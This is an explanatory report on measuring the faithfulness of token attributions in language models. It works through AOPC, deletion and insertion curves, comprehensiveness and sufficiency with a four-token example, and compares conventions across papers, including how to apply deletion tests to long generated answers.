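# How faithful are token attributions for language models? AOPC, deletion curves and what they measure

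## What is a token attribution, and when is it faithful?

A token attribution gives each piece of text in a language model's input a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. The attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the output depends on. Faithfulness matters whenever someone acts on the scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who checks whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who looks for the spurious cue behind an error. An unfaithful explanation misleads both. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must also give its principal reasons, and those must be factors the lender actually scored.

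Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. The usual proxy for attributions is to remove tokens in the order of their scores and record how the output changes. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is one way to summarize these changes in a single number.

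### Tokens, probabilities and log-probabilities

Tokens are the units of text a language model processes. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a line break. The model first turns each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and then computes with those vectors.

Most current chat models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. A decoder takes the sequence so far and computes a raw number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. One entry becomes the next token, joins the sequence, and the computation runs again. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, write the input as $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the output as $y_1,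 \dots, y_n$; each $y_t$ then depends on the whole input and on every output token before it. The probability of a complete answer is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A product of several hundred numbers below 1 is extremely small, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, a token of probability 1 has log-probability 0, a token of probability 0.5 has about −0.69, and one of probability 0.01 has about −4.6. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 changes the probability by only 0.01, but it lowers the log-probability as much as a fall from 1 to 0.5.

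A classifier outputs only a probability for each of a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Classifiers often have a special output layer for this, but a decoder can also classify text. The researcher prompts it for the sentiment and looks at the probability of the label word as the next token. Huang and Chan classify film reviews this way with the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

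### An attribution for a three-word review

The clearest example comes from a far simpler model. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a logistic-regression classifier trained on film reviews. Such a classifier has one weight for each vocabulary word, adds up the weights of the words in a text, and labels the text positive if the sum is above zero. It wrongly labelled the review "Really good movie" negative, because "good" had a weight of +0.231 and "movie" a weight of −0.236. In the training data, "film" tended to appear with high ratings and "movie" with low ones, so the neutral word "movie" had gained enough negative weight to cancel the effect of "good".

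Those weights are already an attribution and need no estimation, because a word's contribution to a sum is its own term. The attribution shows which input tokens the output depended on, and the sign of each weight shows the direction of the effect. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, found that research on attention weights as explanations often had the same goal, whether or not the researchers stated it, and that the implied user was a model developer. They also warned that per-token scores are an explanation only in a very narrow sense. A list of scores leaves out how words work together. Huang and Chan give the example of a long negative review whose decisive phrase is "very little positive", where a high score on "positive" alone would badly mislead a reader.

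A large language model has no such sum, because its tokens interact through many layers. The available methods use gradients, attention weights or altered inputs, and they can only estimate the scores. Their estimates often differ, so they need to be tested.

### Why people's highlights cannot serve as the answer key

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Comparing an attribution with the words people say justify the label tests only its plausibility. For "Really good movie", a plausible attribution puts its weight on "good", while a faithful one gives slightly more to "movie", even though people would find that unconvincing.

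Wang and Culotta then retrained the classifier with extra sentences in which they had swapped sentiment words for their antonyms and reversed the labels. The weight of "good" rose to 0.714, the weight of "movie" moved to 0.028, and the classifier labeled the review positive. A person would highlight the same words in the review for both models, but the faithful attribution changed, so one set of highlights cannot be correct for both.

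Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Correct labels don't help either, because they reflect what the model *should* do, and a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. Explanations can also improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning. Their worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

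Implausible attributions can be valuable because they can reveal that a model relies on spurious cues. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a film-review classifier with a large positive weight on "spielberg" and a negative weight on "seagal" that was larger in magnitude than its weight on "failure". A developer would want to know this, because the classifier could misjudge a negative review of a Spielberg film. Scoring attributions by their agreement with human highlights would penalise the method that revealed these weights.

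Human highlights are also less reliable than the phrase "answer key" suggests. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement between annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It gives 0.84 for short film reviews but 0.46 for hate speech. Even the 0.84 probably overstates agreement, since the two annotators were checking highlights that a language model had proposed. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024), three annotators marked the evidence on claims about climate change. Their average Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for pairs of annotators, was only 0.36.

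*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied removal tests to the human highlights themselves, on six datasets and four types of model. The highlights often did poorly, and the results varied a great deal by model. On five of the six datasets, the highlighted words alone preserved the prediction less well in RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models, than in much simpler classifiers. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, reports a correlation of −0.28 between agreement with human highlights and one removal-based score. This correlation is weak, and it does not justify using either measure as a substitute for the other.

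Faithfulness and plausibility still get mixed up. *Disagreeing Rationales* asks annotators to rate from 1 to 5 whether the highlights "accurately reflect what likely influenced the model's prediction". Annotators who see only the text, the highlights and the predicted label cannot know this, so on Jacovi and Goldberg's view the rating measures plausibility again. People also often found a model's written explanation of its own answer convincing, even when the answer was wrong, in two 2026 studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

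Brandl and Eberle's main result is that, in four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the attribution methods they tried tended to emphasize structural and formatting tokens, which no annotator would mark. The methods may be at fault, or the models may really depend on those tokens. Comparing attributions with human highlights cannot distinguish these possibilities, but an experiment on the model might.

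### The removal idea

The experiment is based on the assumption that removing a token should change the output if the token mattered, and change it little otherwise. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this idea early on to sentiment models in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased one word at a time and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words made the correct label less likely. For example, the network was better at recognising a strongly positive review when "bonehead" was removed from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

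Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that use some form of removal. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. Removal can produce an attribution or check one produced another way. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) use removal to check attributions in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence. They score agreement with the human marks separately because, they argue, such agreement does not establish what the model relied on.

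The check is exact for the logistic-regression classifier, where deleting "movie" raises the sum by exactly 0.236. It can fail elsewhere. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator had marked. Deleting the marked attack lowered the probability of the predicted label by just 0.001. The other attack was enough on its own to support the prediction, so the marked one looked irrelevant when it was only redundant. The check assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified without endorsing it.

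They also argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, for a given model and task or even for a single input, rather than as a yes-or-no property. A short list of scores loses information about the model, so some input will always show a mismatch between the scores and the model, and a counterexample proves little. Removal tests do return a number, but different tests can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders.

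### Three choices and some notation

Covert and colleagues identify three decisions that turn "remove the token and see whether the output changes" into a procedure.

The target score is the number we choose to track. It might be a class probability, a logit, or the log-probability of a whole response. Li and colleagues tracked the score for the correct label, while DeYoung and colleagues tracked the score for the label the model predicted. These labels differ whenever the model is wrong. The chosen label stays fixed as the input changes. For "Really good movie", the target score remains the score for "negative" even if a deletion flips the prediction.

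Studies also differ in how they remove tokens. Carton and colleagues delete the words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which tests several Llama, Qwen and Mistral decoders, replaces the embeddings of the chosen tokens with zero vectors and measures the change in the probability of the correct next token. Other researchers substitute a special mask token. All of these methods can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova caution that the output may then drop because the input is strange, even if no important token was removed.

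Last, a researcher decides how to summarise the changes. They can remove each token alone, remove a fixed share of the tokens at once, or remove tokens one after another and average the drops measured after each removal, as AOPC does.

The notation in this report follows Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*. The input is $x$, with $N$ tokens, and $f(x)$ is the target score for that input. The removal order $r$ is a ranking of the token positions, usually from the highest attribution score to the lowest, and $r_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ positions in it. The function $p(x, r_{1:i})$ returns the input with those $i$ tokens removed, by whatever means the researcher has chosen. After $i$ steps the target score has dropped by

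$$f(x) - f(p(x, r_{1:i}))$$

Edin and colleagues use a toy model that shows the notation at work. It has four inputs, each 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is gone:

$$f(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

With all four tokens present, $f(x) = 1$. The model is a plain sum, so the true attribution is (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4). Ranking the tokens from highest to lowest score gives $r = (4, 2, 1, 3)$, and removing them in that order lowers the target score from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and finally 0. An attribution with the reverse ranking gives $r = (3, 1, 2, 4)$ and the values 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Both sequences start at 1 and end at 0, so only the values in between distinguish the right attribution from the wrong one.

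## How are AOPC and deletion and insertion curves calculated?

A perturbation curve plots the target score against the number of tokens removed. AOPC, the deletion and insertion areas, comprehensiveness and sufficiency all reduce such curves to single numbers. They use much the same simple arithmetic, but conventions differ between papers, so two papers can report quite different numbers for the same curve.

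### A four-token example

Suppose a classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 0.90 on a text of four tokens. An attribution method scores the tokens once, on the intact text, and the ranking then stays fixed. We remove the tokens from the highest score down (most-relevant-first order), restore the text, and remove them again from the lowest score up (least-relevant-first order). The target score after each removal is:

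| Tokens removed | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both columns end at 0.20 because the order of removal doesn't matter once every token is gone. The final value is above zero because a classifier gives each label some probability even on an empty input. A token's effect depends on which other tokens are present, so the effects are not additive. Removing the second-ranked token lowers the probability by 0.20 if the top token is already gone (0.50 to 0.30) and by 0.25 if it is still there (0.85 to 0.60).

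A good ranking should make the middle column fall early and the right-hand column stay high for as long as possible.

### From pixel flipping to AOPC

These curves come from image classification. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through a network, and tested it on handwritten digits. Their pixels ran from −1 (white) to 1 (black), so they flipped a pixel by multiplying it by −1. The output score for the correct digit fell much faster when they flipped the pixels with the highest attribution scores first than when they started with those whose scores were closest to zero.

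Some of the high-scoring pixels were blank background. Flipping the top-scoring pixels of a three turned it into an eight, because the gaps on the left of a three help distinguish the two digits. An evaluation that treated only the pen strokes as relevant would have marked the high background scores as errors.

Bach and colleagues compared curves by eye and called the analysis semi-quantitative. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the curve into a number. They ranked 9-by-9-pixel squares of a photograph by attribution score, replaced them one after another with random pixel values, and averaged the drops in the classifier's score:

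$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all the images. A steep early fall raises the AOPC, so a higher value is better. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the highly relevant regions. Even so, two configurations of the experiment on 5,040 images each took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

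The sum includes $k=0$, where nothing has changed and the drop is zero, and the divisor $L+1$ counts that step. Edin and colleagues leave it out and remove all $N$ tokens:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x) - f(p(x, r_{1:i}))$$

In the example, the drops in most-relevant-first order are 0.40, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, which add up to 2.35. Dividing by $N=4$ gives an AOPC of 0.5875, and dividing by $N+1=5$ gives 0.47. Using $N+1$ instead of $N$ lowers the AOPC by 20% with four tokens, but by only about 1% with a hundred.

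AOPC is negative when removing tokens raises the target score on average, which may happen if the top-ranked tokens were evidence against the label.

### Deletion and insertion areas

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) measured the area under the curve instead of the area over it. For the deletion score, they set an image's pixels to zero in batches, starting with the top-ranked, and recorded the class probability after each batch until the image was blank. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early and the area is small, so a lower score is better. For the insertion score, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restored the top-ranked pixels first. The probability should then rise early, so a higher score is better.

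The usual way to compute such an area is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips beneath them. Writing $f_i$ for the target score after $i$ removals, with $f_0 = f(x)$, the deletion area is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f_{i-1}+f_i}{2}$$

Each strip in the example is 0.25 wide. The average heights are 0.70, 0.40, 0.275 and 0.225, so the deletion area is 0.25 × 1.60 = 0.40.

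For insertion, we start with the empty text, which scores 0.20, and restore the tokens from the top-ranked down. The target score rises to 0.60, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, and the area under this curve is 0.72. These values are the least-relevant-first column of the table, read from bottom to top. This is because restoring only the top-ranked token produces the same text as removing the other three, and the same holds at every later step. Reversing a curve doesn't change the area under it, so the insertion area equals the area under the least-relevant-first curve.

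The equivalence holds only if deletion and insertion use the same replacement for missing tokens. It fails in Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments, where deletion ends at a constant image and insertion starts from a blurred one. They used blur for insertion because restoring an oval patch on a plain canvas might lead a classifier to predict a balloon, and blur reduces the risk of such accidental shapes. They didn't use it for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Text has similar problems, and the choice of replacement can change a score considerably.

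*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on image attributions, argues that deletion is the better test because it starts at the real input and examines the model's behaviour near that input, while insertion starts at an arbitrary baseline far away. This is a good reason to look at the first steps of a deletion curve, but a weaker reason to prefer the whole deletion area, since with a fixed replacement the deletion curve ends at the input where insertion begins. The paper also observes that sharply concentrated maps tend to do well on deletion, while more spread-out maps do well on insertion because they add useful secondary information.

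Some researchers also rescale the curve so that the intact input scores 1 and the fully perturbed input scores 0. This endpoint normalisation turns the deletion area into

$$\frac{D - f_N}{f_0 - f_N} = \frac{0.40-0.20}{0.90-0.20} \approx 0.286$$

The rescaling cannot change which attribution ranks first on a single input, but it can change which ranks first on average over many inputs. After the rescaling, an input whose score falls only from 0.30 to 0.25 counts as much as one whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

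### AOPC and the deletion area carry the same information

Since $f(x)$ is the same in every term of the AOPC sum, we can take it outside:

$$\text{AOPC} = f(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

AOPC is therefore the intact score minus the mean of the curve. In the example, the mean of 0.50, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 is 0.3125, and 0.90 − 0.3125 = 0.5875. With the divisor $N+1$, the mean also includes the starting value of 0.90, so it becomes 0.43 and AOPC is 0.47.

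The trapezoid area differs from this mean only in how it treats the two endpoints. A little rearranging gives

$$D = f_0 - \text{AOPC} + \frac{f_0 - f_N}{2N}$$

or 0.90 − 0.5875 + 0.0875 = 0.40. The values $f_0$ and $f_N$ belong to the intact and the empty text, so they are the same for every attribution of that input. Only AOPC varies, and it enters with a minus sign. The attribution with the highest AOPC must then have the lowest deletion area, and the whole ranking of attributions is the same under both. Averages over a dataset also agree, provided every method is tested on the same inputs. A paper that reports a win on AOPC and another on the deletion area has reported one result twice.

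This holds only if both metrics use the same grid of removal steps. If we remove two tokens at a time, the curve has three points, at 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20. AOPC with divisor $N$ (now 2) then rises from 0.5875 to 0.65 and the deletion area from 0.40 to 0.425, even though the model and the attribution are the same.

The curve also has to run to the end. Suppose we stop after two tokens, and another attribution gives 0.52 and 0.27 where ours gives 0.50 and 0.30. The other attribution has the better AOPC (0.505 against 0.50), but ours has the lower, and so better, trapezoid area (0.55 against 0.5525), because the trapezoid rule gives the last point only half weight. Reversals like this should happen only in near-ties.

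### The area between the two curves

AOPC in least-relevant-first order should be low. In the example the drops are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.2675. Subtracting this from the most-relevant-first AOPC gives the area between the curves:

$$0.5875 - 0.2675 = 0.32$$

The insertion area minus the deletion area is the same number, 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32, and a higher value is better. With the divisor $N+1$, the difference between the two AOPCs would be 0.256.

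The advantage of this measure is that the expected area between the curves is zero for random scores, because the reverse of a random order is also a random order. AOPC can be clearly positive even for a worthless ranking, since removing tokens in random order usually damages a prediction too. A negative area means that the ranking would have done better reversed. Because the measure is a single difference, it doesn't show whether an attribution failed to find the important tokens or failed to put the unimportant ones last.

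### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

In text classification the most familiar versions of these measures come from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Let $R$ be a set of top-ranked tokens and $x \setminus R$ the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the top-ranked tokens, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those tokens, and lower is better. The name is confusing because a high sufficiency score means that the tokens were insufficient.

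The table for the four-token example gives both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $R$ is the top token, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Keeping only that token gives a target score of 0.60, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If $R$ is the top two tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. Comprehensiveness is thus a drop on the most-relevant-first curve, and sufficiency is a drop on the least-relevant-first curve.

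Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank attributions differently. On ERASER's film reviews, gradients scored better than attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097). Shanklin and colleagues show formally that such reversals are possible. Redundant evidence can cause them. In the Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotator's marking scores almost nothing on comprehensiveness, but it scores very well on sufficiency if the marked attack is enough by itself to support the label.

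Someone has to decide how many tokens go into $R$. DeYoung and colleagues first set the number for each dataset to the average length of its human-marked evidence. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that scores with such a cut-off are not comparable across datasets. ERASER's alternative is to measure the drop at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and combine the results:

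$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} f(x) - f(x \setminus R_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of five percentage bins, and $R_k$ contains the tokens up to bin $k$. DeYoung and colleagues also call this AOPC, and define the sufficiency version in the same way. Comprehensiveness takes less compute than a full curve because it needs only five altered copies of a document, while a full curve needs one for every token.

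However, this five-bin average differs from the AOPC of the full curve because four of the five bins lie within the top fifth of the ranking, which gives the early part of the curve most of the weight. The number of tokens in each bin also depends on the length of the text. ERASER's documents average 4,761 tokens in its collection of clinical-trial reports and 16 in e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. One percent is about 48 tokens for the average clinical-trial report but a sixth of a token for the average e-SNLI document, so the e-SNLI result depends on how the code rounds.

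The choice of divisor matters here too, because with only five bins, dividing by six instead of five lowers the score by a sixth. *A Multilingual Perspective* describes the same metric as an average over the bins, which suggests division by five. If $k=0$ stands for an empty selection, its term is zero for comprehensiveness, but for sufficiency it is 0.70 in our example, because no tokens are kept.

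DeYoung and colleagues also report each metric for random token scores, averaged over ten runs, which provides a useful baseline. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. On the film reviews, it had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, about three times the 0.058 for random scores. Its sufficiency was 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random scores.

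### Sufficiency with the opposite sign

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the subtraction and define sufficiency as $f(R) - f(x)$, so that higher is better. They state the change openly and give the sensible reason that sufficiency ought to be a good thing, but a reader who moves between papers can easily get the direction wrong. They report a sufficiency of −0.11 for attention weights on film reviews, which means the model became less confident when it saw only the top 10% of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues report −0.138 for gradient scores on the clinical-trial reports, where the minus sign means the model became more confident.

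Because Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, adding it to comprehensiveness cancels $f(x)$ and leaves $f(R) - f(x \setminus R)$, the score with only the top tokens minus the score without them. In the example, this difference is 0.10, 0.55 and 0.63 for cut-offs of one, two and three tokens. These values add up to 1.28, and dividing by four gives the area between the curves, 0.32.

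Edin and colleagues define sufficiency in yet another way, as the AOPC in least-relevant-first order. It is 0.2675 in the example, and lower is better. It uses the same curve as ERASER's sufficiency but averages over every step, while ERASER samples only a few.

### Different numbers under one name

Other papers calculate "AOPC" in still other ways. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, remove only the ten most important words, regardless of the text's length, and divide the summed drops by eleven. Their BERT classifier scores 7.78 on IMDB reviews and 33.43 on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, evidently in percentage points. Some of the gap is probably because ten words are a much larger share of a one-sentence Rotten Tomatoes snippet than of a typical IMDB review. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification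 Without Connecting Rules*, use a single drop after changing the top 10% or 20% of words, averaged over examples but not over steps. By ERASER's definitions, this is comprehensiveness at one cut-off.

For the one attribution in the four-token example, the most-relevant-first curve can yield any of these values:

| What the "AOPC" is | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean drop over all steps, divisor $N$ (Edin and colleagues) | 0.5875 |
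| The same sum with divisor $N+1$ (as in Samek and colleagues) | 0.47 |
| Two tokens per step, divided by the number of steps | 0.65 |
| Single drop at 25% of tokens (the type used by Ju and colleagues) | 0.40 |
| Single drop at 50% of tokens (the same type) | 0.60 |
| Mean drop in log-probability, divisor $N$ | 1.12 |

Deletion and insertion areas have the same problem with cut-offs. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most image studies go through every pixel, but others stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

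The unit of removal also matters. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compare attribution methods on scanned documents. They point out that text scores can be grouped by token, word or line, and that such choices affect both the explanations and the metrics. They group by word and divide each word's total score by its number of tokens. Without this scaling, words that the model splits into many tokens would tend to rank higher.

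The curve also depends on how negative scores are ranked. Ranking by signed score puts strong evidence *against* the label last, while ranking by absolute size puts it near the top. In Li and colleagues' film review, removing "bonehead" early would raise the curve and lower AOPC, even if the word's negative score were exactly right.

### Probability, log-probability and logit

The last row of the table comes from the same curve as the first, with each probability replaced by its natural logarithm. Changing the scale like this can change how attributions rank. A second attribution whose most-relevant-first curve runs 0.35, 0.35, 0.34, 0.20 would have an AOPC of 0.59 in probabilities, slightly better than our 0.5875. In log-probabilities, its AOPC would be 1.09, lower than our 1.12, because logarithms give more weight to differences between low probabilities.

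Removing a token can even move a label's logit and its probability in opposite directions, because the probability depends on the logits of all the labels. A token can raise the predicted label's logit and still lower its probability by raising a rival label's logit more. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a feature a weak positive contributor. Suppose there are two labels, both with a logit of 3, so that each has a probability of 0.50. Removing one token lowers the first label's logit to 2 and the second's to 0, which raises the first label's probability to 0.88. This removal counts in favour of an attribution that ranked the token first if the effect is measured in logits, but against it if the effect is measured in probabilities.

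Bach and colleagues plotted both the probability and the raw score before the softmax for their example digits. Few later papers plot both, and readers can often tell which one a paper uses only from its definition of $f$.

### The two meanings of "RISE"

Petsiuk and colleagues used deletion and insertion to evaluate the attribution method RISE. RISE covers random parts of an image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average class probability over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet50 classifier, for example, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for the older method Grad-CAM.

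Recent work on language models uses the method's name, RISE, for the metrics. *DeltaTrace* (2026) calls the area under the deletion curve the "RISE deletion score" and ranks tokens by their signed scores to compute it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, also has a "RISE" insertion score, for which *higher* is better. In one of its comparisons, eight methods score between 0.529 and 0.726. The method at 0.726 is the best of the eight, but it would be the worst if these were deletion scores. Both papers also report Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which uses the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order.

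## How is a deletion curve computed for a long generated answer?

For the classifier in the four-token example, computing the curve meant tracking one probability and scoring five texts. A reasoning model may read a thousand tokens and write several hundred more before it reaches an answer. The evaluator then has to choose which part of that output to track, and removing one token at a time takes a lot of compute.

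Several papers from 2026 compute the curve in much the same way. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the deletion test in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* to evaluate FlashTrace, their method for attributing a whole span of output at once. *DeltaTrace* reuses their examples and test, and *Tracing the Evidence* adapts the test for VTRACE, a method for models that also read images.

### The procedure

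1. Run the model once on the intact prompt and store everything it writes, including the reasoning.
2. Choose the target span, which is the part of the response whose probability the curve will track. All three papers use the reasoning and the answer together.
3. Compute the attribution and rank the prompt tokens that may be removed. The response tokens stay in place, so discard any scores they received.
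4. Divide the ranked tokens into about 20 equal groups. Replace one group after another, starting with the highest-ranked, until no removable token is left.
5. After each replacement, give the model the altered prompt followed by the stored response, and read off the probability of each response token. This is teacher forcing. The model writes nothing new, and the probability of each token assumes that all the earlier response tokens came out exactly as before.
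6. Rescale the curve so that the intact prompt scores 1 and the fully perturbed prompt scores 0.
7. Take the area under the rescaled curve.

Teacher forcing takes little compute because a transformer computes the next-token probabilities for every position in parallel. Scoring a stored 500-token response takes one forward pass (one run of the network over the whole sequence), while writing it took 500 successive steps. A curve with 20 groups of tokens needs 21 passes, including one for the intact prompt, however long the prompt is. Removing tokens one at a time from a 1,024-token prompt would need 1,025. With 20 groups, each further attribution method adds only 19 passes, because the intact and fully perturbed prompts are the same for every ranking.

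Deleting tokens in groups makes the curve coarser. Five percent of 1,024 tokens is about 51, so one step can remove a whole sentence of evidence, and the order of tokens within a group has no effect on the curve. With 20 groups and the trapezoid rule, even a perfect ranking cannot score below 0.025, which is the area when deleting the first group takes the curve to zero.

The three papers differ in the details:

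| | Pan and colleagues | *DeltaTrace* | *Tracing the Evidence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | Joint probability of reasoning and answer | Summed log-probability of the response and its end-of-sequence token | Length-normalised likelihood of the response |
| Replacement for text | A baseline token, such as padding | End-of-sequence token | Padding token |
| Ranking | By score | By signed score | By absolute score |
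| Treatment of the curve | None given in the formula | Rescaled, clipped to 0–1, never allowed to rise | Rescaled, clipped to 0–1, never allowed to rise |

The first column follows Pan and colleagues' written definition, which probably isn't exactly what their code computes. The joint probability of a few hundred tokens is practically zero even for an intact prompt, so their average of about 0.35 on mathematics problems is very unlikely to be a mean of raw probabilities. *DeltaTrace* lists almost exactly the same figures for FlashTrace and describes the released test as a rescaled one that masks with end-of-sequence tokens. The written definition also masks 5% of the *remaining* tokens at each step, which would leave 36% of the prompt in place after 20 steps, whereas the grid printed beside it (5%, 10% and so on up to 100%) goes up by 5% of all the tokens.

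### Which response to store

*Tracing the Evidence* generates responses of up to 2,048 tokens with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. If the model samples its tokens instead, the stored response may be unusual. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) prompt each model 500 times and keep the most frequent response. That works for short outputs, but 500 samples of a long chain of reasoning may well all be different.

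Pan and colleagues keep only responses with a correct final answer, because the reasoning behind a wrong answer is likely to be flawed. But developers often want an attribution because the model got something wrong. In an appendix, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that only the recovery rate, the share of known evidence tokens among the highest-ranked tokens, needs this filter, and they repeat one task without the filter. *Tracing the Evidence* applies no filter and reports correct and incorrect answers separately.

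The attribution and the test should also have the same target. Pan and colleagues compute the competing methods' scores for the answer tokens alone, but test every method on the probability of both the reasoning and the answer. FlashTrace makes a second pass that targets the reasoning, so its target is closer to what the test measures. Some of its advantage may come from this mismatch.

### Which prompt tokens may be removed

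A chat prompt usually contains a question and often a passage to read, along with template tokens that mark whose turn it is. *Tracing the Evidence* never removes the template tokens. This is sensible because breaking the format could lower the probability of almost any response, but it means the test cannot show whether the high scores Brandl and Eberle saw on structural tokens were right.

Whether the question's words are removable matters more, because few responses stay likely once the question is gone. If those words are removable, a method can get a low deletion area by ranking them first, without finding the evidence in the passage. On MMStar, one of the visual benchmarks in *Tracing the Evidence*, VTRACE has a deletion area of 0.352 when only image patches are removable and 0.180 when the question's words are removable too. The seven competing methods also have lower areas in the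 second setting. Areas from the two settings aren't comparable, because the fully perturbed endpoint depends on which tokens are removable. A researcher who wants to know which sentence of a passage supports an answer should leave the question intact.

Many methods score sentences instead of tokens. For long prompts, Pan and colleagues run the perturbation methods by masking one sentence at a time and giving every token its sentence's score, which they say typically cuts the running time by a factor of 20 to 50. All the tokens in a sentence are then tied, so if a 5% boundary falls inside the sentence, the order in which its words are deleted depends on the sorting routine. The filler words in a high-scoring sentence are also deleted before the one word that matters in the next-ranked sentence. This can hurt sentence-level methods in a token-level test, although it can help them when the evidence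 is a whole sentence.

Using sentences in both the attribution and the test is cleaner. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts of about 15 sentences. A full curve for such a prompt would need only 16 forward passes, even without grouping. The paper sums token scores to get sentence scores. Summing favours long sentences, while averaging favours short sentences with one high-scoring word. Sums are easiest to defend for a method like DeltaTrace, whose token scores add up to a measured change in log-probability.

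### How a long response dilutes the score

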